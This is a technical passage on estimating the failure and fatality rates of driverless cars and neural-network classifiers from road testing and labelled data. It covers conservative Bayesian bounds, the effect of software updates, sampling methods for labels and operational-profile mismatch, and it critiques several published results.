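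Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted growth models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. The models gave different forecasts, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After correcting for these biases, the researchers estimated a median distance to the next disengagement of 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They recommend such forecasts for planning tests but not for judging safety. Judging safety requires a forecast for the car after its latest update, and if that update made the car much worse, the model's forecast would not reflect the change until the next failure.

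### Evidence from outside the test

If testing cannot prove enough, developers might rely on their record with earlier products, or on mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini examined both and concluded that neither closes the gap. They began with testing itself. An observer who starts out ignorant of the failure rate, in a particular mathematical sense, and then sees t₀ hours without failure should put the chance of surviving a further t hours at

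t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is one in two, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of the system surviving a million must essentially have believed in those odds before testing.

A good development record adds less confidence in a new system than one might expect. If a company's method has produced an adequate system n times out of n, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new system falls short. This calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between software projects.

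A proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, so the real system can still fail if the description is wrong. This is a greater obstacle for a pedestrian detector, which has no complete specification to check a proof against. Redundant components reduce the chance of failure less than multiplying their individual failure probabilities suggests, because they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence, but not dramatically.

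They accept that very reliable systems exist. The Bell telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, but people learned this only after using many copies for a long time. They advise designing the surrounding system so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, for example, designers could not assume a failure probability below 10^−4 per demand for safety-critical software.

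### Conservative Bayesian inference

Companies know something about a car before they put it on the road, and Bayesian inference can take this knowledge into account. The assessor expresses the knowledge as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then updates the distribution with the test results. When there are few or no failures, however, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which assessors often choose for mathematical convenience. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by letting the assessor specify only part of the prior. Zhao and colleagues extended it in 2019 to cover tests in which failures occur.

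The assessor first states a belief that the evidence can support. In one example, the assessor is 90% confident that a car's fatality rate is at most ε = 1.09 × 10^−10 per mile, a hundredth of the human rate. This confidence might rest on a simple emergency-stop system with no learned parts, which engineers can verify by conventional means. The assessor does not specify how the 90% is spread below ε or the other 10% above it.

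Infinitely many distributions fit this belief. The next step is to find the least favourable one, which leaves the lowest confidence in the claim after the test. Suppose the claim is that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, meaning its fatality rate is no higher than p = 1.09 × 10^−8. If nobody has died, the least favourable distribution puts the whole 90% at ε, because a clean record supports ε less than it supports any lower rate. It puts the remaining 10% just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record is weaker evidence against the rate than it would be against any higher one.

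Finally, the assessor applies Bayes' theorem to these two points. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

0.9(1 − ε)^n / [0.9(1 − ε)^n + 0.1(1 − p)^n]

Confidence reaches 95% at 69 million miles under the least favorable distribution that fits the stated belief. This is a quarter of the 275 million miles that the zero-failure bound requires. The table shows how the mileage changes with the initial belief.

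| Confidence before the test that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Most of the assessor's final confidence comes from the prior belief. An assessor who starts at 90% confidence needs the driving only to raise the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, and one who starts at 95% needs no driving at all. Yet the belief is so strong that establishing it by the 3/p rule would take about 27 billion miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that how to justify such strong beliefs still needs investigation.

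The method is more practical when the reliability requirement is modest. A vehicle on a farm or industrial site, for example, might be allowed one failure per 1,000 miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that its failure rate is ten times lower than that needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 under the zero-failure bound.

### After people have died

Once the car has killed people, the conservative method requires more driving than the alternatives. Zhao and colleagues took a case with 43 deaths and calculated how many miles would give 95% confidence that the fatality rate was at least 20% below the human rate. Two Bayesian calculations with conventional priors give about 6.4 billion miles. The conservative method gives 79 billion, even for an assessor who began with 90% confidence that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers.

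Zhao and colleagues describe the difference as 10 to 20 times, but the upper part of that range comes from a comparison with Kalra and Paddock's 5 billion miles. That figure is for the easier claim that such a car is better than human drivers at all. When both figures are for the same claim, the ratio is about 12.

The requirement rises so much because the deaths change which prior is least favourable. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a fatality rate below 10^−15 per mile, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. After 43 deaths, the least favourable distribution puts all 90% at that floor, where that many deaths would be almost impossible. The deaths are therefore overwhelming evidence against the favourable belief, and restoring it takes tens of billions of miles of driving. By then the car's observed fatality rate would be a twentieth of that of human drivers.

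Zhao and colleagues defend this caution on grounds of public safety. But the result depends on a floor that no road test could check, and raising it to 10^−12 would cut the requirement from 79 billion miles to about 45 billion. The least favourable distribution also implies that the car is probably ten million times safer than human drivers, which an assessor who thinks it is probably 100 times safer does not believe. Adding whatever else the assessor believes about the car would be more sensible than treating 79 billion miles as a target.

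### Independent miles and constant risk

These calculations treat miles as independent demands with a constant failure probability. Some miles can be riskier than others as long as the test contains the same mix of conditions as later use, so a summer of driving doesn't give a bound on the failure probability for the following winter.

Dependence between miles is harder to deal with, because a large fleet can accumulate miles quickly without meeting many different conditions. Ten thousand cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover 275 million miles in 46 days. Suppose they all operate in one city and share a fault that only a certain kind of storm triggers, and that such a storm comes on one day in 1,000. The fault then has only 46 chances to appear, one per day, however many miles the cars drive. The probability that no such storm comes during the test is 0.999^46, or about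 95%.

Zhao and colleagues consider independence an acceptable approximation in many practical cases, and in 2020 they left modelling dependent failures to later work. The approximation seems reasonable for unrelated errors on ordinary roads, but less so for a fleet whose cars all run the same neural network.

### What a software update does to the evidence

A failure-free record applies only to the software version that produced it. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Applied strictly, this rule resets the record to zero with every update. If Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars received new software each month, each version would drive about 1.8 million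 miles. Driving that far without a death would show only that the version's fatality rate is below 150 times the human rate.

Salako and colleagues consider the rule too severe, since a small change rarely makes a system much less reliable. They propose counting the old evidence together with an argument that the new version is no worse than the old. This argument is strongest when developers add an independent safety monitor and change nothing else, because the new system should then fail only on demands where the old one would also fail. It is weaker when they fix a known defect, since fixes sometimes introduce new defects. Confidence in the argument should then reflect how often similar fixes have made similar systems worse. Retraining a neural network fits neither case well, because it can change the network's response to any image.

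Small doubts about the update can add millions of miles to the driving required. Zhao and colleagues considered a car whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence under the 90% prior belief. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further driving. With 99% confidence that it is no worse, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and with 80% confidence, about 170 million.

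The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed because the assessor had a direct reason to believe that the old version was extremely safe, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. If the direct reason applies equally to the new version, for instance because the emergency-stop system is unchanged, the assessor can start again from the 90% belief and needs only 69 million miles.

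### Bootstrapping from safe operation

Companies usually start with a few vehicles and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how much confidence this practice can justify. They calculated the chance of completing a stated future period without a mishap, which is often what an operator or insurer needs to know, rather than a bound on the failure rate over unlimited use.

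The calculation starts from the probability that the system has no dangerous faults. In case it does have them, the calculation again assumes the least favourable failure rate. If the initial confidence that there are no dangerous faults is 92%, a period of safe operation gives 95% confidence that the system will operate safely over a following period about five times as long. At the least favourable failure rate, a fault had a 70% chance of staying hidden so far but has an 83% chance of appearing in the longer period ahead.

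If the fleet stays the same size, two months of safe operation support another ten. A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. For example, if five vehicles run safely for two years, those 120 vehicle-months support 600 more. The original five would take ten years to use them up, but if ten new vehicles join every month, the fleet would do so in about ten months. Bishop and colleagues suggest adding vehicles more slowly at first, which extends the period to about 15 months in this example.

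Failure-free operation supports predictions of future safety only if the vehicles keep making the same kinds of trips in the same environments, their software does not get worse, and mishaps on different demands are independent. There must also be good grounds for the initial confidence that the software has no dangerous faults. For 95% confidence that a period 100 times as long as the past one will be free of mishaps, that initial confidence must already be about 95%, so the safe operation adds almost nothing. A single mishap caused by the software would disprove the belief that it had no dangerous faults.

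The approach suits driverless metro trains and mining trucks, which have limited tasks in a controlled environment. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have much confidence that a car meant for all public roads is free of dangerous faults. For such cars, they offer an approximation that is based on confidence in a low failure rate and holds only for a short period of testing.

In the first weeks of operation, the safety of other road users depends almost entirely on the initial confidence, which can be badly misplaced. Bishop and colleagues mention that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. In a later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), they cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how wrong a prior safety assessment can be.

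### Injuries and crashes as substitutes for deaths

Another response is to count less severe but more frequent events, which reduces the mileage needed. Kalra and Paddock report 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers.

| Event counted | Miles without the event to show a rate no higher than the human one (95% confidence) | Miles for an 80% chance of showing a true 20% improvement |
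|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Injuries and crashes matter in their own right, and these comparisons are within reach of a large fleet. To draw a conclusion about deaths, however, an assessor must also know how many injuries there are for each death:

deaths per mile = injuries per mile × deaths per injury

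For human drivers, there is about one death for every 71 reported injuries. A driverless car that halves the injury rate also halves the death rate if this ratio stays the same, but saves no lives if its injuries are twice as likely to be fatal. The ratio could change in either direction. A car that never speeds should have fewer severe crashes, but a car that occasionally fails to see a pedestrian may hit that person without braking, whereas a human driver would often have slowed down first.

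Measuring the ratio of deaths to injuries for the driverless car does not reduce the driving required. By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 71 injuries is fatal takes about 212 injuries without a death. At the human injury rate, that many injuries would take 275 million miles, the same distance as before. A car with half as many injuries per mile would need twice the distance.

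The ratio therefore has to come from other evidence, and the most promising source is the physics of collisions. A pedestrian's chance of surviving an impact at a given speed should not depend on who or what was driving, so an assessor could record the speed and type of each collision and estimate the risk of death from human crash data. This requires a weaker assumption than assuming a single ratio, but it still does not account for any kind of fatal crash that has not yet occurred in a milder form.

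Underreporting also affects the ratio of crashes to deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimate that human drivers may have 382 crashes per 100 million miles when unreported crashes are included, about twice the reported 190. That would mean about 350 crashes per death instead of 174. A company that records every minor collision would therefore look worse than it should when compared with human crash rates based on police reports.

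Disengagements are more frequent still, but they are a poor proxy for deaths. Zhao and colleagues point out that safety drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily, and that some dangerous moments pass without anyone noticing. As the car improves, its safety driver may also trust it more and watch the road less closely, so the disengagement rate could fall partly because supervision has worsened. To infer deaths from disengagements, an assessor would need the ratio between them to stay stable while both the car and its driver change. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) caution in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that software updates and changing environments may undermine even the simpler assumption of a constant failure rate.

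## Estimating failure probability from labelled test data

Most developers already have labelled test images, so the obvious first estimate of a network's failure probability p is its test error, the share of those images it gets wrong. As with accuracy, this estimate works only if the images are a random sample from the operational profile. The labels must also be correct, and the developers must not have used the images to build or choose the network.

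Developers often break the first condition on purpose. Dong and colleagues note that developers usually collect balanced data because they want the network to do well on every kind of input. If half the pedestrians in a test set appear at night but only 10% of those in operation do, night-time misses count five times as much in the test error as they should. An assessor who knows the true proportions can easily correct for this.

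Reusing a test set is harder to correct for. A team might test 20 networks on the same 1,000 images and keep the one with the fewest errors. If each network truly fails 1% of the time and the networks err independently, the chosen network will typically show about five errors instead of the expected ten.

Label errors limit what any test set can establish. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect network will appear to fail 1% of the time, so the test cannot confirm a failure probability p of 1 in 10,000. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues point out that no classifier can reach zero error when people label the same image differently (*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, 2023). More careful data collection can reduce this error, but better training cannot.

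### Dividing the input space into cells

Correcting for day and night still treats all night scenes alike. Dong and colleagues carry the same correction much further, by dividing the input space into cells so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. Their reliability assessment model is the most developed attempt to get a better estimate of p than test error. It calculates

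p = Σ wᵢ pᵢ

where wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and pᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell.

They demonstrate the model on a challenge posed by Siemens Mobility, in which a network classifies points in a unit square. The two classes could stand for red and green traffic lights. The calculation has four steps.

1. Divide the square into 250 by 250 cells, each with sides of 0.004. This is just below 0.004013, the smallest distance between two data points with different labels.
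2. Estimate each cell's weight by kernel density estimation. This method places a smooth bump on every data point and adds up the bumps, so the total is high where data are dense. The height at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, gives its weight.
3. Draw random points within each cell, run the network on them, and record the share that it misclassifies.
4. Multiply each cell's weight by its misclassification rate, and add up the results.

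The third step requires a correct label for every cell. If a cell contains labelled data, it takes its label from that data. If those labels conflict, Dong and colleagues cautiously assume that the network always fails in that cell. If a cell is empty, they use the majority vote of the network's own predictions as the label.

### The assumption that classes lie apart

The first step relies on r-separation, which Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) defined and measured in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Data are r-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart. For images, Yang and colleagues measure distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

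The closest two training images with different labels were 0.737 apart in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 0.212 apart in CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. Both distances are about seven times as large as the changes researchers usually allow when constructing adversarial examples. In a third collection, SVHN, the distance was 0.094, but only after Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 images because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy example.

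Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on any r-separated data. Using r-separation to assign labels to untested inputs is more demanding because the separation must also hold for those inputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the underlying distributions. The smallest distance between classes in a sample can shrink but not grow as data are added. In two synthetic examples by Dong and colleagues, the estimated separation was 0.0044 for sparse data and 0.0020 for dense data.

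For a pedestrian detector, there may be no minimum distance between images with a person and images without one. As the light fades, an image of a person in dark clothes gets closer to an image of the same road with nobody on it. Dong and colleagues believe that some separation exists in any real classification problem, but they recommend estimating it again as labelled data accumulate and redrawing the cells if the estimate changes.

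### Why the estimate falls below the test error

The table gives the results for the Siemens example and the two other synthetic datasets.

| Dataset | Test error | Average failure rate, all cells weighted equally | Estimated p | Reported 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 |
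| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 |

In the Siemens example, it makes sense that the weights raise the estimate of p above the equally weighted average, because data are densest near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes. But the estimate is less than a third of the test error, a difference that Dong and colleagues attribute to the network's robustness.

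This explanation is not convincing. The data are assumed to represent the operational profile, so if the test points came from the same source, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of p, and the two figures should differ only by chance. With 1,000 test points, for example, a network with a true p of 0.0049 would have less than a 1 in 200,000 chance of making 18 or more errors (a test error of at least 0.0180).

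The vote in empty cells is a more likely cause. Suppose the correct label in an empty cell is red, and the network labels 80% of the points there green. Green wins the vote and counts as the correct label, so the calculation records a failure rate of 20% instead of 80%. If the network labels every point green, the recorded rate is zero. If each cell has only one correct label, the vote can never raise the estimate, and it lowers it wherever the network is usually wrong.

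Many cells could easily be empty, since even 10,000 data points would fill at most 16% of the 62,500 cells. If the data are the training points, the cells with data do little to correct the estimate, because the network misclassifies only 0.05% of those points. The other two datasets fit this explanation, since the estimate is about a tenth of the test error for the sparse data but two-thirds of it for the dense data.

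Voting can also produce false failures. If the true boundary between red and green runs through an empty cell, a perfect network will give both labels there, and the calculation will count the less common one as wrong.

To justify the vote, Dong and colleagues assume that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. They concede that this is a strong assumption if there are regions where the network performs very badly, and suggest finding such regions or paying people to label more inputs. A safety assessor needs to know about these regions. If a detector misses everyone in a dark coat against a dark wall, it would still get a perfect score from the vote on such images.

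### Checking the upper bound

The upper bound in the Siemens example is only 0.2% above the estimate. Dong and colleagues calculate it as

upper bound = estimate + 1.96 × √variance

Their results list a variance of 0.000004, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.002. With that value, the formula gives a bound of 0.0088, but the published bound is 0.004899. The published bound matches the formula only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation, and the same is true of the other two datasets. The column is therefore probably mislabelled and the bounds calculated as intended.

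Even so, the bound is too tight. The variance formula treats the errors in different cells as independent, but each bump in the density estimate has a width of 0.2, or 50 cells, so if the estimated weight of one cell is too low, its neighbours' weights probably are too. Dong and colleagues admit that independence is hard to justify and say they assume it largely to keep the mathematics tractable. The bound also does not account for wrong labels in empty cells, which may matter far more. In all three examples, the test error is well above the bound.

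### From points to images

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so dividing the range of each pixel in two would already produce about 10^236 cells. For images, Dong and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and can reconstruct an approximate image from them. They then estimate the operational profile in this smaller space, which has 8 dimensions for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10.

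Robustness still has to be tested on pixels, so the method turns each compressed image back into a picture. It then defines a region around that picture containing every picture whose pixels all differ from it by at most 0.3 for MNIST or 0.1 for CIFAR-10. The method selects some of these regions at random, estimates the failure rate in each by multilevel splitting, a sampling method for rare events, and takes a weighted average of the rates as the final estimate. Sampling reduces the computation, but at 6.7 seconds per region, 25,000 CIFAR-10 regions would still take nearly two days if processed one after another.

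These changes remove the empty cells by ignoring them. All the regions surround images already in the dataset, so a kind of scene missing from it contributes nothing to the estimate. The variance now reflects only the choice of regions and leaves out any error in the estimated profile or in each region's failure rate.

The weighting also seems to count the operational profile twice. If the dataset represents operation, a random sample of images already contains more of the common scenes, and Dong and colleagues then give those scenes extra weight. Suppose 90% of images show day scenes, which a network always gets right, and 10% show night scenes, which it gets wrong a tenth of the time. The true p is 1%, and a plain average would estimate it correctly. If the two kinds of scene take up equal volumes of the compressed space, the extra weighting reduces the total weight on night scenes from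 10% to 1.2%, and the estimate falls to about 0.12%.

Dong and colleagues applied the method to networks with ordinary training and to networks with adversarial training, which uses images altered to make the network fail.

| Dataset and training | Test error | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
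| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

The estimated p is one-fiftieth of the test error for the ordinary MNIST network and nearly four times the test error for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training almost doubles the test error but cuts the estimated p by two-thirds, so the two measures rank the networks in opposite order.

The way images vary within each region determines which CIFAR-10 network would fail less often in use. Dong and colleagues assume that every image in a region is equally likely, which amounts to adding independent noise to each pixel. In real camera images, a change in lighting alters many pixels together. If pixel noise of the assumed size is rare in use, the test error is the better guide.

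The estimates also depend heavily on how the method handles high-dimensional data. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version, which divided the compressed space into cells and examined the 170,000 with the greatest weight. Its estimate for an MNIST network was 3.65%, more than 77 times the later version's estimate of 0.047% for what appears to be the same network, since the training and test errors match.

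### Robots and a hospital model

Dong and colleagues also tested networks that detect objects for two robots. Adversarial training lowered the estimated p for a simulated underwater vehicle, whose failure estimate also feeds into a fault tree for the whole mission. It was less successful for a physical ground robot that had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign, where it cut mean average precision, a detection score averaged over the classes, from 0.99 to 0.80 on test images. (Their discussion quotes a drop from 0.98 to 0.81, which matches the training images.) The score for one-way signs fell from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make a network less reliable when it reduces accuracy too much.

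The estimates for both robots cover only classification, not whether the network locates an object correctly, detects it in time or keeps track of it. Dong and colleagues define a demand as the frame in which an object first comes into view, so that demands are roughly independent. This is a good choice, but it leaves out later frames in which the network might lose the object.

The closest thing to an independent check was done on a model that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The model has only 11 inputs, and the estimate of p agreed with one from 100,000 simple random samples. However, Dong and colleagues don't explain where the labels for those samples came from. If they came from nearby patients in the dataset, the agreement supports the sampling method but not the accuracy of the labels.

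According to Dong and colleagues, nobody has a dependable way to learn a high-dimensional operational profile from sparse data, to label regions that contain no data, or to decide how inputs vary within a small region. Rare failures inside a region are also difficult to measure, and a representative sample of regions is difficult to choose on a limited budget. They expect these problems to be easier for driverless cars, which have produced millions of miles of data. They doubt that any other method is as rigorous with weaker assumptions.

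Labelling a random sample of operational data is arguably such a method. It doesn't need cells, separation between classes or a density estimate, but it needs the operational profile to stay the same after the test. Its main drawback is the cost of the labels.

### Getting more from each label

A deployed camera can easily collect unlabelled images, but labelling them takes human time. In medicine, a single label may require a biopsy. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) tested two ways of choosing which images to label.

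The simpler method uses the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Li and colleagues used 20% of the labels on the 80% of images where the network was most confident, and the other 80% of the labels on the remaining images. They then weighted the results to reflect each group's true share of the images. On MNIST, this matched the precision of simple random sampling with between 20% and 38% as many labels.

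They repeated the test with networks trained on data in which two digits, such as 7 and 1, had swapped labels. These networks were often wrong with high confidence. The method needed about three to four times as many labels as random sampling, because most of the errors were among images the network classified with high confidence, and these had received few labels. The method is therefore of limited use for assessing whether a network is trustworthy, since it works only when the network's confidence is.

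Their preferred method instead uses the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, which represent the features it has extracted from an image. The method picks a small sample in which these outputs have nearly the same distribution as in the whole collection. It needed about half as many labels as random sampling, including for steering networks whose camera images the researchers had darkened, brightened or partly covered. For a network with 98.7% accuracy, it needed only about 30% fewer labels.

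Most of the labels in a representative sample go to images that an accurate network gets right. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, deliberately look for failures and then correct for having done so. In its basic form, the correction is

estimate of p = (1/nN) Σ zᵢ/πᵢ

Here N is the number of images in the collection, n is the number labelled, zᵢ is 1 if the network fails on image i and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability of choosing that image on each draw. If a doubtful image is ten times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling, a failure on it counts a tenth as much. Guerriero and colleagues use a more elaborate version that favours groups of doubtful images as it finds them, but makes a fifth of its choices at random.

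They compared the methods using 200 labels per test and repeated each test 30 times. The table shows two variants, one that uses low confidence and one that combines confidence with a measure of how much an image differs from the training data. A precision above 1 means a smaller average squared error than random sampling.

| Network's true accuracy (dataset) | Failures found: random | Failures found: confidence | Failures found: combined | Precision relative to random: confidence | Precision relative to random: combined |
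|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.1% (MNIST) | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| 98.7% (MNIST) | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| 93.6% (CIFAR-10) | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 80.7% (CIFAR-10) | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| 70.5% (CIFAR-100) | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The confidence variant found the most failures but gave a less precise estimate than random sampling for all five networks. A likely reason is that it seldom chooses images on which the network is confidently wrong, so the few it finds get very large weights in the estimate. The combined variant found fewer failures but was more precise for three of the networks, including the two most accurate. A developer who wants failures to fix should therefore choose a different variant from an assessor who wants to estimate p.

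Guerriero and colleagues also observed that random sampling and the method of Li and colleagues usually overestimated accuracy. For random sampling, the cause is small sample size rather than bias. With 50 images and a network that is 99.05% accurate, the chance of seeing no failures is 62%, and the estimated accuracy was 100% in 18 of 30 repetitions with a small sample. A confidence bound would have prevented the mistake, since 50 successes without a failure show only that the failure probability p is likely below about 6%.

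In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) added five more sampling methods and found that they beat the older ones in almost every setting. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) proposes also using the labelled failures to improve the network, which makes up for some of the labelling effort. But once developers have trained on those images, they need new ones to estimate the new network's failure probability.

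Machine-learning researchers work on the same problem under the name active testing. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) describes an approach in which a second model predicts which labels would be most informative and is updated as the labels arrive. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines active testing with prediction-powered estimation, which in its basic form uses a model to guess the outcome for every unlabelled image, then corrects the average guess by the average error on a randomly chosen labelled sample. Poor guesses make the result less precise but do not bias it. The same idea could improve the cell-based model if people labelled randomly chosen points from the empty cells and assessors used the results to correct the network's vote.

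All of these methods still need many labels when p must be very small. Suppose a confidence score flags 1% of images as doubtful. If an assessor labels about 300 of the flagged images and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 flagged images fail, so flagged images contribute less than 1 in 10,000 to p. But an assessor who does not already trust the score must also sample the other 99%, and showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those fail takes about 30,000 labels with no failures.

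## When testing conditions differ from operating conditions

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1 person in 10,000 by day, 1 in 1,000 on dry nights and 1 in 100 on rainy nights. Its developers test it mostly by day, but its operator runs it in a rainy city with busy evenings. The table shows how much each condition adds to the failure probability p under the mix of encounters in testing and the mix in operation.

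| Condition | Miss rate | Share of tests | Adds to p in tests | Share of operation | Adds to p in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.0001 | 90% | 0.00009 | 60% | 0.00006 |
| Dry night | 0.001 | 9% | 0.00009 | 30% | 0.00030 |
| Rainy night | 0.01 | 1% | 0.00010 | 10% | 0.00100 |
| Total | | 100% | 0.00028 | 100% | 0.00136 |

The same network fails almost five times as often in operation as in the tests. Nearly three-quarters of its operational misses happen on rainy nights, which make up only 1% of the tests.

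### Reweighting the test results

If the assessor knows both mixes, the standard repair is importance weighting. Each test result counts in proportion to how much more common its condition is in operation than in the tests:

estimate of p = (1/n) Σ wᵢ zᵢ

Here n is the number of tests, zᵢ is 1 if the network fails test i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the share of operation that occurs under test i's condition divided by that condition's share of the tests. The weights are 0.67 for a day test, 3.3 for a dry night and 10 for a rainy night. On average, the weighted estimate equals the correct value, 0.00136.

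Weighting the tests makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted tests dominate the result. Statisticians often express this loss of precision as an effective sample size. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) defines this as the number of samples times the square of the mean weight, divided by the mean squared weight. For 10,000 tests in the example, the mean weight is 1 and the mean squared weight is 2.4, so the effective sample size is about 4,167.

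Even that figure is too optimistic here. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) argue in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the formula rests on too many approximations to be more than a rule of thumb. It uses only the weights and ignores where the failures occur. In the example, most of the uncertainty comes from rainy nights, and the weighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 1,230 encounters drawn at random from operation. The tests include just 100 rainy-night encounters, with one expected miss and a 37% chance of none. If there are none, the estimate will average 0.00036, about a quarter of the true value.

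Weighting can't help with conditions that nobody tested, since there are no results to weight. Suppose 2% of the operator's encounters happen in snow, none of the tests did, and the other 98% of encounters follow the mix in the table. Then p could be anywhere from 0.0013, if the detector never fails in snow, to 0.0213, if it always does. Narrowing that range requires either tests in snow or an assumption about how often the detector fails there.

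The calculation also assumes that the rainy nights in the tests resemble those in operation. If the tests took place in drizzle and the operator's city gets downpours, a weight of 10 corrects for how often it rains but not for how hard. In their paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for frequencies within each group of scenarios as well as across groups. Assessors can divide the conditions more finely, but then each condition has fewer tests.

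### A bound that allows for the mismatch

When a system has passed every test, there are no failures to reweight. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what can be concluded from such a record when the mix of demands in operation differs from the mix in testing. They had in mind nuclear protection systems, which must shut down a reactor in response to several kinds of event. At the Sizewell B power station in England, for example, engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

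Among the combinations of failure probabilities that a clean record does not rule out, the method looks for the one that would be worst in operation. This combination puts all the failures in the condition with the fewest tests relative to its use, which gives the bound

p ≤ ln(1/α) × max (oᵢ / nᵢ)

where oᵢ is the share of operation in condition i, nᵢ is the number of tests in it, and ln(1/α) is about 3 for 95% confidence.

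If the detector in the example passed all 10,000 tests, rainy nights would determine the bound, because they make up 10% of operation but only 100 of the tests. The bound would be 0.003, ten times as high as if the test mix matched operation, so the 10,000 tests would give the same bound as 1,000 matched tests. An assessor who ignored the mismatch would claim a bound of 0.0003, less than a quarter of the true p. This error is plausible, since the detector has about a 6% chance of passing all 10,000 tests.

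Testers can also use the formula to decide where to add tests. Another 900 tests on rainy nights and 2,100 on dry nights, all without a failure, would bring the bound back down to 0.0003. With the original mix of conditions, reaching that bound would take another 90,000 tests.

If the operating mix is uncertain, Bishop and Povyakalo recommend extra tests for the rarest classes of demand. In their example, one of five classes gets only six of the 3,000 tests because engineers expect it to account for 0.2% of demands. If it turned out to account for 10.2%, the bound would be 40 times as high. With 300 extra tests of that class, a 10-percentage-point error in any class's share would make the bound at most 2.3 times as high.

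The bound is a low-effort safeguard for a reactor, where engineers can list the kinds of event that can occur. It is less useful for a car, because it does not cover conditions missing from the list.

### Why the operating mix is hard to know

An assessor may have estimated the operational profile badly from the start. A company might take the share of rainy nights from weather records and overlook that more people call a taxi when it rains. Better data would fix this, whether the assessor counts encounters by condition or estimates a density over images, as Dong and colleagues did.

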